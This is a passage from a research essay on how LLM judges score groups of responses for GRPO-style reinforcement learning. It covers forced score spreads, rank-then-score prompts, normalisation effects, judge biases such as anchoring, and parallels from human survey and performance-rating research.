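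| 9.5, 8, 8, 5.5 | +1.22, +0.17, +0.17, −1.57 |

The rule has the largest effect in the first two rows. It forces two of the four equal scores apart, and training then strongly encourages one response and discourages another.

In the third row, a spread of 0.2 gives the same rewards as a spread of 4. GRPO in effect imposes its own spread rule, because it rescales any scores that differ to a standard deviation of one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. Scores of 8.1 and 8 then have the same effect as scores of 10 and 6.

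Besides splitting ties, a minimum-spread rule can change the rewards in a lopsided set, like the one in the last two rows. Three responses share the top score of 8, so without the rule they get equal encouragement. The smallest change that satisfies the rule raises one of them to 9.5, and that response then gets about seven times as much encouragement as either of the other two.

Developers would want to split ties because a group of tied rewards gives a model no training signal. *PAPO* (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model trained on rewards of 0 or 1. The share of training samples lost because every response in the group was right, or every response was wrong, rose from about 40% to 69% as the model improved. A saturated judge causes the same problem when its score is one part of a larger reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when the judge gives every response in a group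 the same score, the ranking of the responses depends entirely on the other part of the reward.

Whether a forced signal is better than none depends on how the judge breaks ties. If it breaks them at random, the effects cancel out in the long run and training is only noisier. But if it consistently favours longer responses, for example, the model learns at full strength to write longer answers, even though the judge considered the responses equally good.

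### Evidence that normalisation magnifies tiny differences

Researchers have not tested this with forced scores, but they have studied what happens when dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between scores. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found this problem in models that generate images. Their reward models gave very similar scores to images made from the same prompt, so the standard deviation was small and dividing by it turned trivial differences into large rewards, which the researchers call an illusory advantage. The size of each update is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation. As training went on, the scores kept rising while the images got worse, becoming unnaturally dark with one reward model and oversaturated with another.

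To fix this, they compared the images in pairs and used each image's share of wins as its reward. This improved the overall score on their own benchmark by 5.84 percentage points. Win rates still force a spread, though. If a judge ranks four images consistently and never declares a tie, their win rates are always 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, however similar the images are. The method works only if the judge identifies the better image more reliably than it estimates the size of the difference.

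Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the division in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They treat each reward as true quality plus noise. After the division, every group contributes the same amount of variation to training, even if almost all of it is noise. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 prompts with an ordinary reward model, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the win rate from 48.74% to 52.57% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. In mathematics, where the reward was an exact 0 or 1, the division made little difference, as their explanation predicts.

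Other work suggests the same. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the error of a GRPO update. The limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the variance doubles it. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that perform long tasks and rarely succeed, and found that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards was the only difference between catastrophic training runs and harmless ones.

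The amplification is not always so damaging. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies models that recommend lists of items and are rewarded based on how many people named those items. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can give a list with an item named by one person out of 40 the same reward as if all 40 had named it, when the other lists in the group score nothing. But the paper calls this a worst case, and the division still helped when the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model.

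### Why forced scores can undo the remedies

One remedy is to leave out the division. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains how to do this in a widely used training library, but warns that the size of the updates will then depend directly on the raw scores. A developer can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts, instead of a single group's.

Both options protect training only if the judge gives nearly equal responses nearly equal scores. Without the division, scores of 8.1, 8, 8 and 7.9 give rewards of +0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1, which hardly affect the model. The forced scores 10, 8, 8 and 6 give rewards of +2, 0, 0 and −2, so the nonzero rewards are twenty times as large. The spread rule restores the amplification that the developer removed, and no setting in the training software can switch it off because it now happens inside the judge.

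Filters that remove groups with equal scores have the same weakness. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains how three training methods treat the standard deviation differently: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO changes which groups take part in training. DAPO leaves out groups whose scores are all equal. The dynamic sampling function in NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo*, part of another training library, also selects only prompts with a non-zero standard deviation. A judge that follows a minimum-spread rule never gives a whole group equal scores, so the filter would let every group through, including those it is meant to remove.

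A single extreme score also changes the rewards of the other responses, because it shifts the mean and the standard deviation. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) addresses this problem for judges that score from 1 to 10 and often change their ranking from run to run. It splits each score into yes-or-no thresholds (at least 2, at least 3 and so on), normalises each threshold separately and adds up the results. Across three benchmarks, the average improved by 1.2% to 3.3% relative to the standard methods.

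Their method limits the effect of one stray score, but it could not detect a forced one. In the set 10, 8, 8 and 6, the response scored 10 passes two thresholds that the others fail, and the response scored 6 fails two that the others pass. Adding up the results from each threshold without extra weights gives about +4.6, 0, 0 and −4.6, which is the same pattern GRPO produces, but with larger numbers.

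### Rewards built from rank order alone

Some researchers have gone further than any spread rule and thrown the gaps away on purpose. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, rank the responses in each group by their reward-model scores and replace the scores with evenly spaced numbers from +2 to −2:

A = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4 / (G − 1)

where G is the number of responses in the group. Four responses always get +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2. This is a forced spread of exactly four points, and it is the same for a group of near-identical responses as for a group that ranges from excellent to useless.

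The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 model on summarising, chat and following instructions, with eight responses per prompt. Their rank-based method reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. They also had GPT-5 compare answers from the rank-trained and GRPO-trained models. For the largest model, GPT-5 preferred the rank-trained version in 54–58% of comparisons at the end of training on summaries. At the end of training on chat, it preferred that version in 56–59%, although the rank-trained version had won fewer than half at some earlier points.

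Part of the speed may come from larger updates rather than better information. With groups of eight, the formula Choi and colleagues derive gives the random part of each update about 1.7 times the squared length it has under GRPO. They also link the faster progress to larger updates. A GRPO run with a higher learning rate would be a useful comparison.

They trust ranks because developers usually train reward models on comparisons, so these models learn which response is better more reliably than by how much. Prompted judges may also rank more reliably than they score. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judges assessed descriptions of a simulated spacecraft landing, either by scoring each one or by ranking a group. For both judges, the rankings agreed better with the simulator's reward than the scores did. The stronger judge was worse at scoring than the weaker one because it gave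 so many 0s and 9s that half of the pairs it had to separate were tied. When it ranked the same descriptions, only 2.7% of pairs were tied.

*RRC* (2026) compared two ways of turning a judge's output into rewards. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model that reasons before it answers, the AlpacaEval 2 result was 31.4% with rewards based on token probabilities and 36.4% with rewards based on rankings.

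These results support using ranks as rewards, but they are not evidence for a minimum-spread rule in a prompt. In *GOPO*, the reward model scores every response normally and a program spreads the scores afterwards, so the original scores are still available to anyone who needs a pass mark or an average. With a spread rule in the prompt, the judge writes only the forced scores, and nobody can recover the ones it would have given without the rule.

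Rank rewards also share one of the rule's faults, because one response has to come last even when the whole group is good. When Niu, He and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics in *From Absolute to Relative*, a correct solution could get a negative reward simply because the other solutions were better, so they capped the penalty for correct answers at just 0.001.

On writing tasks, which have no correct answer to check, Niu and colleagues used only ranks. The model they trained started at about 70 on WritingBench and reached about 73 when trained on the scores of either of two existing reward models. Converting those scores into ranks added 0.76 points for one reward model and 1.59 for the other. Training with a reward model that they had taught to rank several responses together brought the result to 81.33. Most of the benefit therefore came from ranking the responses more accurately,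 and only a little from discarding the gaps between scores.

For mathematics, they also built a reward that combines correctness with rank. A correct answer starts at 1 and a wrong one at 0, and the rank adds at most 0.1. The ranking can therefore separate two correct solutions without lifting a wrong solution above a correct one.

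## What changes when the judge must rank before it scores?

A minimum-spread rule distorts scores even when the judge ranks the responses correctly. Ranking first adds another risk, because the ranking is part of the input when the judge writes the scores. If the ranking is wrong, the scores will probably be wrong too.

### How a written ranking affects the scores

In joint scoring, each score depends on the ones already written. A ranking written first affects all of them in the same way, so the probability of a ranking r and a set of scores s is

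P(r, s) = P(r) × P(s | r)

Suppose the judge has written "Ranking: B, A" and the prompt requires the scores to follow the ranking. The judge is now unlikely to give A the higher score, although judges sometimes break instructions. If the ranking is wrong, a judge that follows instructions well will repeat the mistake in its scores more reliably than one that follows them badly.

Here is an example with one error. A judge would give A an 8 and B a 7 if it scored them without ranking, and both scores would be right. But it has written that B is better. The nearest scores that fit the ranking depend on the required gap:

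| Rule | A | B | Total squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Follow the ranking, ties allowed | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Follow the ranking, at least 1 point apart | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Follow the ranking, at least 4 points apart | 5.5 | 9.5 | 12.5 |

If the rule allows ties, the ranking error changes each response's score by half a point. If the rule requires a four-point gap, the same error moves A from one point ahead to four points behind.

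The judge may not find the nearest scores, because it also writes the scores one at a time. If it scores A first and still gives it an 8, then under a one-point rule it must give B a 9, which is two points too high.

A written ranking also hides the judge's uncertainty. Suppose the judge ranks A first in 60% of runs and B first in 40%, and always gives the winner an 8 and the loser a 7. Over many runs, A averages 7.6 and B averages 7.4, a small gap that reflects the uncertainty. But in any single run, one response leads by a full point. The score probabilities from that run and their mean don't show the uncertainty either, because nearly all the probability is on scores that fit the ranking. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score probabilities narrowed in a similar way when it wrote an explanation before its score.

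Besides carrying an error forward, a ranking could affect the scores in two other ways. No published experiment seems to test any of the three with an actual rank-then-score prompt, but some have close relatives:

| Possible effect | Example | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| Carried error | B outscores A only because the ranking put B first | Experiments with earlier scores, labels and answers in the judge's input |
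| Even spacing | Four responses get 9, 8, 7 and 6 whatever their quality | None |
| Reasons that justify a gap | The judge exaggerates a small fault in A to explain why it scored lower | Experiments with verdicts on pairs and misleading labels |

The judge may space its scores evenly because a ranking doesn't show how far apart the responses are in quality. A judge that has written "B, A, D, C" could then score them 9, 8, 7 and 6. Anyone with responses of known quality could check this.

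### Do earlier scores influence later ones?

In psychology, anchoring is the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight LLM judges for it. The judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, and a 4 or higher counted as acceptable. In one condition, the judge received only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, the prompt also presented the text as a revision, with an attempt number and a score supposedly from an earlier evaluation. That score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text's quality.

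Scores fell for seven of the eight judges by more than the choice of texts could easily explain. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. The effect was much weaker for code reviews than for summaries, creative writing or factual answers.

For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's token probabilities showed a 93% chance that the score would begin with a 5 when the prompt left out the extra information. With the information included, that chance fell close to zero, and almost all of the probability moved to 4. Whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. But on a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27.

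The creative-writing result matters for rankings because a low rank, even without a score attached, might lower a text's score if a sign of an unfavourable judgement is enough to do so. In that example, the note about a revision alone lowered the average from 5.00 to 4.80, and the full set of details lowered it to 4.36. But the experiment can't show that the earlier score caused the drop, because the prompt also added the attempt number and the revision note.

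Seeing an earlier result also affected how a model chose categories. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort messages from a company's marketing campaigns into three classes and compared its answers with human labels. Of 167 messages it classified correctly on its own, GPT-4.1 switched 17 to a wrong label when the prompt presented that label as an earlier result. In a separate group of messages that an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it wasn't shown the old label and 11.3% when it was.

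A warning to disregard the earlier result removed the loss of accuracy on the messages but did not reduce the drop in scores on the one summary where the researchers tried it. Step-by-step analysis increased that drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. A rank-then-score prompt instead instructs the judge to follow what it wrote earlier.

The earlier score in that experiment came from outside the judge, but Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, studied scores that the judge had written itself. GPT-4 rated news summaries on four qualities in a single output, starting with coherence (how well the sentences fit together) and then consistency (whether the facts match the article). Its scores for these two had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. An incoherent summary can still be accurate, so such a high correlation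 suggests that GPT-4 mostly copied its first score when giving the second.

Part of it could be a halo effect, in which a general impression pulls all the scores together. That could occur even if GPT-4 scored each quality in a separate call. Stureborg and colleagues tested the effect of order by moving coherence to different places in the list, using the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rank correlation between the model's coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. This is some evidence that earlier scores interfere with later ones, but the drop in correlation is small.

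Newer judges may also have a weaker halo effect than those figures suggest. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judges with human raters on the same traits in two sets of school essays. On one set, the median halo was 0.19 for judges, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. Some researchers still avoid the risk by having judges assess one criterion per call, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) normally does.

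Perhaps the closest parallel to a wrong ranking is a wrong answer that the judge writes before it reads anyone else's. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) studied this in a loop that used the judge's scores to revise answers repeatedly. Writing its own answer first gives the judge something to check others against, but on a task the judge could not solve, doing so made the results worse in both runs. In one run, the final answers were exactly as correct as the judge's own faulty answer, even though the scores looked excellent throughout.

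### Does it matter whether the verdict or the reasons come first?

If earlier text shapes later text, the order of reasons and scores should matter too. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, asked four GPT models to rate 25 sets of dialogues for problems such as repetition and contradiction. A 10 meant severe problems, so a higher score was harsher. With one GPT-4 version, the average was 3.13 when the model gave only a score, 3.26 when it gave reasons after the score and 5.34 when it gave reasons first. The first two averages are almost the same, which makes sense because reasons written after the score can't change it.

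The effect was not universal. A later GPT-4 version averaged 7.54 with reasons first and 7.69 with the score first. Chen and colleagues had no human scores, so it is unclear whether the harsher ratings were more accurate.

A ranking at the top of an answer is closer to a verdict than to a list of reasons. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared prompts that put the verdict first with prompts that put evidence first. Five judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model and paraphrased the same content, so a tie was the right answer.

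When the judges gave a verdict and then explained it, they called almost no ties, although the prompt allowed them. They called ties in 82–94% of cases when they instead wrote notes with quotations, scored each summary from those notes, and then ranked the two. This second method scores before ranking, the reverse of a rank-then-score prompt.

Order may not be the main reason for the improvement. A third prompt named four criteria but, as printed, still put the verdict before the explanation, and ties rose to 71–84% with it too. The paper describes this prompt as making the judge reason before deciding, but if the judges followed the printed format, most of the gain came from naming the criteria.

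Tapwal and colleagues also checked whether judges' explanations justify a verdict after the fact. They added false labels stating which summary came from a language model and which from an older summarising program. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1. The new wording matched the false labels in about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25–35% of Llama's, but in no more than 10% for the other three judges. So some judges adapt their reasons to irrelevant information. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would also invent faults to explain a required score gap.

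The same study suggests that judges sometimes change a verdict after writing it. When the researchers replaced the false labels with true ones, judges that had put the verdict first changed it in 76–85% of cases, compared with 5–22% for judges that had written evidence first. However, the new labels gave the judges a reason to reconsider, whereas a rank-then-score prompt adds no new information between the ranking and the scores.

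Reasoning first can also reduce ties. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 difficult requests. It called ties on 18.5% of them when it reasoned before the verdict and on 43.5% when it gave only the verdict. This is compatible with Tapwal and colleagues' result, because they used paraphrases while Yorke used answers from different models. In both cases, reasoning may have helped the judge gauge how different the responses were.

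But some of the extra distinctions in Yorke's experiment were unstable. When she ran the same prompt again, the outcome changed on 21.2% of requests with reasoning and 5.6% without it. The version without reasoning also left out instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of output order.

The effect of reasoning also depends on the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest judges held steady or improved slightly.

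Many models now reason at length before they answer, so they may settle on a ranking, or even on scores, before writing either in the answer. An explanation-first format does not prevent this. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) examined the reasoning of three such models on moral questions and found that they often took a side within the first third of the analysis. How often they did so depended much more on the model than on whether the prompt asked for the verdict or the explanation first. For these models, changing the order of the answer may have little effect on the scores.

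### The case for ranking first

Besides helping the judge notice real differences, ranking first can prevent scores that contradict a correct ranking. Suppose A deserves an 8 and B a 7, but separate calls give A a 7 and B an 8. The total squared error is 2. If the judge first ranks A above B, the closest scores to the original ones that don't contradict the ranking are 7.5 each, and the error falls to 0.5. If the scores must also differ by at least one point, the closest are 8 for A and 7 for B, which are correct.

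When the ranking is correct and the rule allows ties, moving the scores to the nearest set that fits the ranking can never increase the total squared error. This is because the sets of scores that fit a ranking form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. Moving an outside point to the nearest point of such a region brings it closer to every point inside, including the true scores.

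A required gap breaks this guarantee unless the true scores are at least that far apart. If A deserves 7.6 and B deserves 7.4, a one-point rule turns accurate scores into 8 and 7. The argument also doesn't apply if the ranking is wrong, as the misranking example shows.

The outcome therefore depends on whether judges rank more accurately than they score. The spacecraft-landing experiment in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* suggests that they do. With ties counting half, the scores put 57% of pairs in the right order for one judge and 55% for the other. The rankings got 64% and 66% right, a clear improvement that still left about a third of the pairs in the wrong order. The paper attributes many of these errors to a mismatch between the goal in the prompt and the simulator's reward.

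When two landings were almost equally good, both methods were close to chance. Ranking errors are therefore most likely between close responses, whose scores are also the ones a minimum-spread rule changes most. The judges did not score the landings after ranking them, so the experiment can't show how many ranking errors would carry over into the scores.

The best direct support for comparing first comes from *AffectOmni*, in which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about people's emotions and intentions in videos. During training, a judge scored candidate answers in groups of four. In one version it scored each answer separately, and in the other it saw all four and was told to compare them before scoring and to produce a ranking that told them apart.

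Separate scoring put more than 73% of the scores between 9 and 10. Comparative scoring raised the variation within each group, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, from 0.049 to 0.138. The trained model's accuracy on a benchmark of human intentions rose from 69.78% to 71.89%.

The gain in accuracy may not come from the scoring method alone. *AffectOmni* reports the same two figures elsewhere, one for training with a reward for attention to people and the other for training with a second reward for describing events in order. If these are the same runs, the second reward could explain some or all of the improvement. The paper does not check the new scores against human ones, so the wider spread could reflect real differences between the answers, the instruction to tell them apart, or both.

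A judge can also compare responses without writing a ranking first. With the batch prompt from Park and colleagues, for example, the judge reasons about all the answers and then writes only scores, so no written ranking constrains those scores.

Seeing responses together can widen the gaps between a judge's scores without making the judge more accurate. *J1* (2025) describes judges trained on the same preference pairs to assess two responses either together or separately. The judge that scored them together left larger gaps between the better and the worse response, and its scores clustered around fewer values. On a benchmark of verifiable answers, a version that saw both responses and only named the winner was right 58.8% of the time, averaged over the two orders of presentation. The judge that scored each response alone was right on 53.8% of pairs and tied on 9.4%, or 58.5% accuracy if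 ties count as half.

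## What happened when people were made to rank first or to spread their ratings?

Survey researchers ran into score compression long before anyone used a language model as a judge. When surveys ask how important equality, freedom and happiness are, many people rate all three as very important. To get more varied ratings, some researchers have people rank the values before rating them, much as a rank-then-score prompt has a model rank responses before scoring them.

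### Ranking values before rating them

Beatty, Martin and colleagues, in *Improving Value Ratings*, a 1996 conference paper, tested this method on 788 students and 421 of their parents in four countries. Some participants simply rated nine values on a nine-point scale. Others ranked the values, did an unrelated task and then rated them. The table gives the share of people in each group who gave the same rating to at least five of the nine values:

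| Country | Students, rating only | Students, ranking first | Parents, rating only | Parents, ranking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 49.8% | 18.2% | 29.5% | 22.3% |
| Germany | 45.8% | 14.1% | 15.2% | 14.5% |
| Denmark | 30.4% | 12.0% | 21.6% | 18.4% |
| France | 17.9% | 4.4% | 23.3% | 19.2% |

Ranking first made a large difference to the students' ratings, although the French result could be due to chance, and had no clear effect on the parents' ratings. Beatty and colleagues suggest that students have had less practice in thinking about their values, so ranking helped them work out what mattered most. The figures fit this explanation fairly well. Outside France, students who only rated gave more identical ratings than the parents did, and ranking first reduced the number to the parents' level or below. But the parents filled in the questionnaire at home, where they had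 time to read all of it before rating anything, and this may have had the same effect as ranking.

The researchers included the unrelated task so that people would be less likely to match their ratings to their ranking just to be consistent. A rank-then-score prompt has no such task and requires the judge's scores to follow its ranking, so the instruction alone could produce some of the extra spread, even if ranking did nothing to improve the judge's judgement.

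Ranking also takes longer than rating. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey of American adults, cites an estimate of three times as long. A quicker method is to pick only the most and least important values and then rate the whole list. In experiments with lists of 9 and 18 values, rated on scales of 1 to 10 and 0 to 100, ranking first and picking the extremes first both spread the ratings more than rating alone.

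When people picked the extremes, a statistical model with a few underlying attitudes also explained the pattern of their ratings better. In two mail surveys of the general public, ratings from this method were more robustly related to other variables the researchers measured.

### More spread does not mean more accuracy

The relations with other variables are the most valuable of these results, because a wider spread alone doesn't show that the ratings are better. People who broke every tie by tossing a coin would also spread their ratings. If ratings consist of people's real opinions plus noise with the same variance, the correlation between ratings and opinions is 0.71. If random tie-breaking then adds noise with twice the variance of the original noise, the standard deviation of the ratings rises by 41% but the correlation falls to 0.50.

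Researchers call a measure reliable if it gives similar results when they repeat it, and valid if it captures what they want to measure. Testing validity usually requires comparing the results with an outside criterion. For example, if ratings of values are valid, people who rate honesty as very important should be more likely to disapprove of dishonest behaviour.

Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, found that ratings of values were more valid overall than rankings. Participants both ranked and rated 42 values, stated their attitudes to 30 controversial issues and judged the ethics of 74 behaviours. The researchers examined 36 associations, 18 between a value and a related attitude and 18 between honesty and judgements of dishonest acts.

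Maio and colleagues also divided the participants into thirds by how much their ratings differed from one value to another. Ratings tended to be more valid than rankings in both the lowest and the middle third. This weakens the case for forced distinctions, because people who give many equal ratings should benefit most from ranking if their ties hide real differences. Perhaps many of them did regard the tied values as about equally important. Like ipsative scores, rankings also don't show how important a person considers each value in absolute terms. Someone who considers honesty essential may still rank it tenth, behind nine other essential values. Ranking 42 values is also hard, so mistakes may explain some of the rankings' lower validity.

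In *Survey Research*, a review of survey methods, Krosnick (1999) favors rankings over ratings. He cites several studies in which rankings were more reliable, and others in which rankings were more valid when the two methods correlated differently with an outside criterion. He attributes tied ratings to satisficing, or giving an acceptable answer with little effort. For example, a tired respondent can rate every value "very important". People with less education and people nearing the end of a questionnaire give more identical ratings, which fits this explanation.

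Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, checked this explanation by leaving out the people who didn't distinguish between the values. The remaining ratings gave results similar to those researchers usually get from rankings. So the two methods seem to give different results mainly for people who rate many values the same. The similarity alone doesn't show which method is more accurate for those people, because ranking is one of the two methods being compared.

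The two sides may be describing different people. Some people rate values equally to save effort, and they may give better answers if a ranking makes them think. Others have thought about the values and see no difference between them, so a ranking forces them to invent one.

Reliability also can't show whether ranking or rating is the better measure. Krosnick lists a 1980 study by Rankin and Grube among those that found rankings more reliable. *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites the same study as finding that ratings had somewhat higher predictive validity. These findings can both be true, because a person who always breaks ties in favour of the first value on the list will produce very stable rankings, but the order of the tied values won't reflect that person's opinions.

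### Group averages can hide the difference

The General Social Survey experiment compared the two methods using 13 qualities that parents might want in a child, such as honesty, good manners and self-control. In the ranking versions, people picked the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. The researchers gave the top quality a 5, the next two a 4, the seven in the middle a 3, the next two a 2 and the bottom one a 1, so every person's scores averaged 3. In the rating version, people rated each quality separately from 1 to 5 and could give all of them a 5.

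In *The measurement of values in surveys*, Alwin and Krosnick (1985) analysed data from the same survey. Rating and ranking put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole, but the latent structure behind the answers differed. Earlier studies with other lists of values had found that ratings and rankings produced similar average orders but matched much less well for individual people, mainly because ratings allow ties. A forced-spread prompt could likewise put systems in a sensible order on average and still give inaccurate scores to individual responses.

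### A test for invented distinctions

Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, examined whether rankings create differences where people feel none. His data came from a 2006 survey of American adults on five values: freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality. Participants saw every possible set of three and chose the most and least important value in each. Each pair of values appeared together in three of the ten sets, so the survey recorded three choices between them. A person choosing at random would favour the same value all three times in only a quarter of cases.

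Jacoby also checked whether the choices formed a consistent order. Someone who prefers freedom to equality and equality to morality should also prefer freedom to morality. In a second round of the survey, after that year's elections, the participants ranked the five values directly. Among the 812 people who had completed all ten sets, the rankings represented the earlier choices quite accurately. Five values are much easier to rank than 42, which may be one reason his result is more favourable to rankings than Maio and colleagues' result.

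Repeating a comparison is a good test here because the researchers want to know people's own opinions. If someone chooses freedom over equality every time, the preference is probably real. Consistency is weaker evidence for an LLM judge, because it can make the same mistake every time, such as preferring the longer of two equally good responses.

### The direction of the ranking can change later ratings

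Whether people start ranking from the top or the bottom can also affect their later ratings. In *Effects of rank ordering stimuli on magnitude ratings* (Schwarz and Wyer, 1985), students ranked six environmental issues by importance and then rated them. Students who ranked from most to least important gave more extreme ratings than those who ranked from least to most important.

The effect carried over to a different subject. In another of the 1985 experiments, described in *Der Einfluß von Rangordnungsaufgaben auf nachfolgende Denkprozesse* (Schwarz, Knäuper and Higgins, 1991), people ranked the qualities of a spouse and then rated the importance of environmental problems. Those who started their ranking with the most important quality rated the problems as more important than did those who started with the least important quality.

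Schwarz and Wyer thought that people started their ratings from the same end of the scale as their ranking and did not move far enough away from it. Schwarz and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they had 80 students rank five university subjects by enrolment and then estimate how many students attended the University of Hanover. The average estimate was 15,100 after ranking from largest to smallest and 19,300 after ranking from smallest to largest. The researchers suggest that working downwards draws attention to smaller things. The difference could be due to chance, since it falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.09).

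The example prompt at the start has the judge rank from best to worst. These experiments give some reason to suspect that ranking from worst to best would produce different scores, even if the order of the responses were the same.

### People often stretch the scale on their own

In some tasks, people spread their ratings without any instruction. In experiments on judgements of weights, the sizes of squares and the sweetness of lemonade, ratings depended on the other items in the set. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, describes this with a formula:

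J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's position in the range, from 0 for the lowest item to 1 for the highest. F is the share of items below it, and w, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much R and F each count. The result, J, also runs from 0 to 1 and converts directly to the rating scale.

If w is 0.5 and 70% of the other items are lower, an item exactly halfway up the range has a J of 0.6, which is 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. If only 30% are lower, J is 0.4 and the rating is 3.4. The rating drops by more than a point even though the item and the range are the same. In one experiment, the rating of a middle-sized square differed by about a quarter of the scale, depending on whether most of the squares were large or small.

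Parducci also tested the formula with money. One group of participants won between 1 and 21 cents per round, with large sums more common. The other group won between 7 and 27 cents, with small sums more common. Both groups won 14 cents per round on average, but satisfaction averaged 4.5 out of 7 in the first group and 3.4 in the second. With w at 0.5, the formula predicted 4.5 and 3.5.

It also predicts that better prizes can make people less satisfied. If the first group won 30 cents on half of the rounds that had paid 21 cents, its average satisfaction should fall from 4.5 to 4.0, because every other prize would then look smaller.

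Taken literally, the formula puts the best item in any set near the top of the scale and the worst near the bottom, however similar they are. People who judge items only against one another therefore spread their ratings as if a strict rule required a minimum spread. But ratings of personal values bunch together, presumably because people compare freedom or honesty with less important things that are not on the list. When an LLM judge scores responses together, the scores could spread out or bunch together, depending on whether the judge compares the responses mainly with one another or with a fixed standard such as a rubric.

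### Forced grades at work

Managers often rate nearly all their employees highly, or give them all similar ratings. Some companies respond with a forced distribution, which fixes the share of employees who must receive each grade. General Electric required managers to rate 20% of employees as top performers, 70% as average and 10% as poor. A forced distribution is more like a minimum-spread rule than ranking values is, because managers must spread their ratings even if everyone has done equally well.

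*Rater Reactions to Forced Distribution Rating Systems* (Bull, Schleicher and Green, 2008) reports two experiments in which raters found a forced distribution harder to use and less fair than a more traditional rating scale. Raters also reported more difficulty and less fairness when the people they rated differed little in performance, which is when a spread rule has to change the scores most. These reactions affected their confidence in giving employees feedback. The experiments measured reactions and not errors, but the raters' difficulty was at least a sign that the grades might not fit, and a judge that returns only numbers gives no such sign.

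Forced distributions can nevertheless improve workers' performance. In *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (2013), some participants worked on a task while others acted as supervisors and gave them ratings that determined their bonuses. Workers were about 6% to 12% more productive when supervisors had to give differentiated grades than when supervisors could rate freely. The benefit was less clear when participants had already worked under the free system, and the forced system did harm when workers could easily sabotage each other.

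These results do not show that the forced grades were more accurate. Workers may simply have tried harder because a bonus depended on getting a better grade than their colleagues. That would be useful to an employer, but a judge's comparison cannot improve responses that are already written.

The 2010 working paper version of *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* reports that workers also produced more in later periods when supervisors chose to differentiate without a rule requiring it. At least part of the benefit may therefore be available without forcing supervisors to rate workers differently when they performed equally well.

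### What carries over to language models?

Experiments on people can suggest what to test in language models, but they can't predict the results, partly because the causes of bunching may differ. Krosnick attributes bunching to fatigue and lack of motivation, but a language model doesn't get tired towards the end of a questionnaire. Ranking would not necessarily fix the other possible causes described earlier, such as missed errors.

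In Yorke's experiment, GPT-4.1 called more ties when it didn't reason first. This may parallel satisficing, in which people give equal ratings to save effort. But the extra distinctions the model made with reasoning were not necessarily accurate.

A survey of values measures what people care about, while an LLM judge assesses a response that may contain a factual error or a faulty proof. A method that helps people discover their own priorities may therefore not help a model find an error. Surveys also combine answers from hundreds of people, so their quirks can partly cancel out. Averaging repeated runs of one judge won't remove the biases they share.

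Picking the extremes first is probably the most promising method to borrow. A prompt could have the judge name the best and worst responses and then score all of them, with ties allowed and no required gap. The judge would still have to compare the responses, but it wouldn't have to strictly rank the ones in between. The survey results make this worth trying, and human scores for the same responses could serve as the outside criterion.

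## Does forcing a distinction reveal a real difference or invent one?

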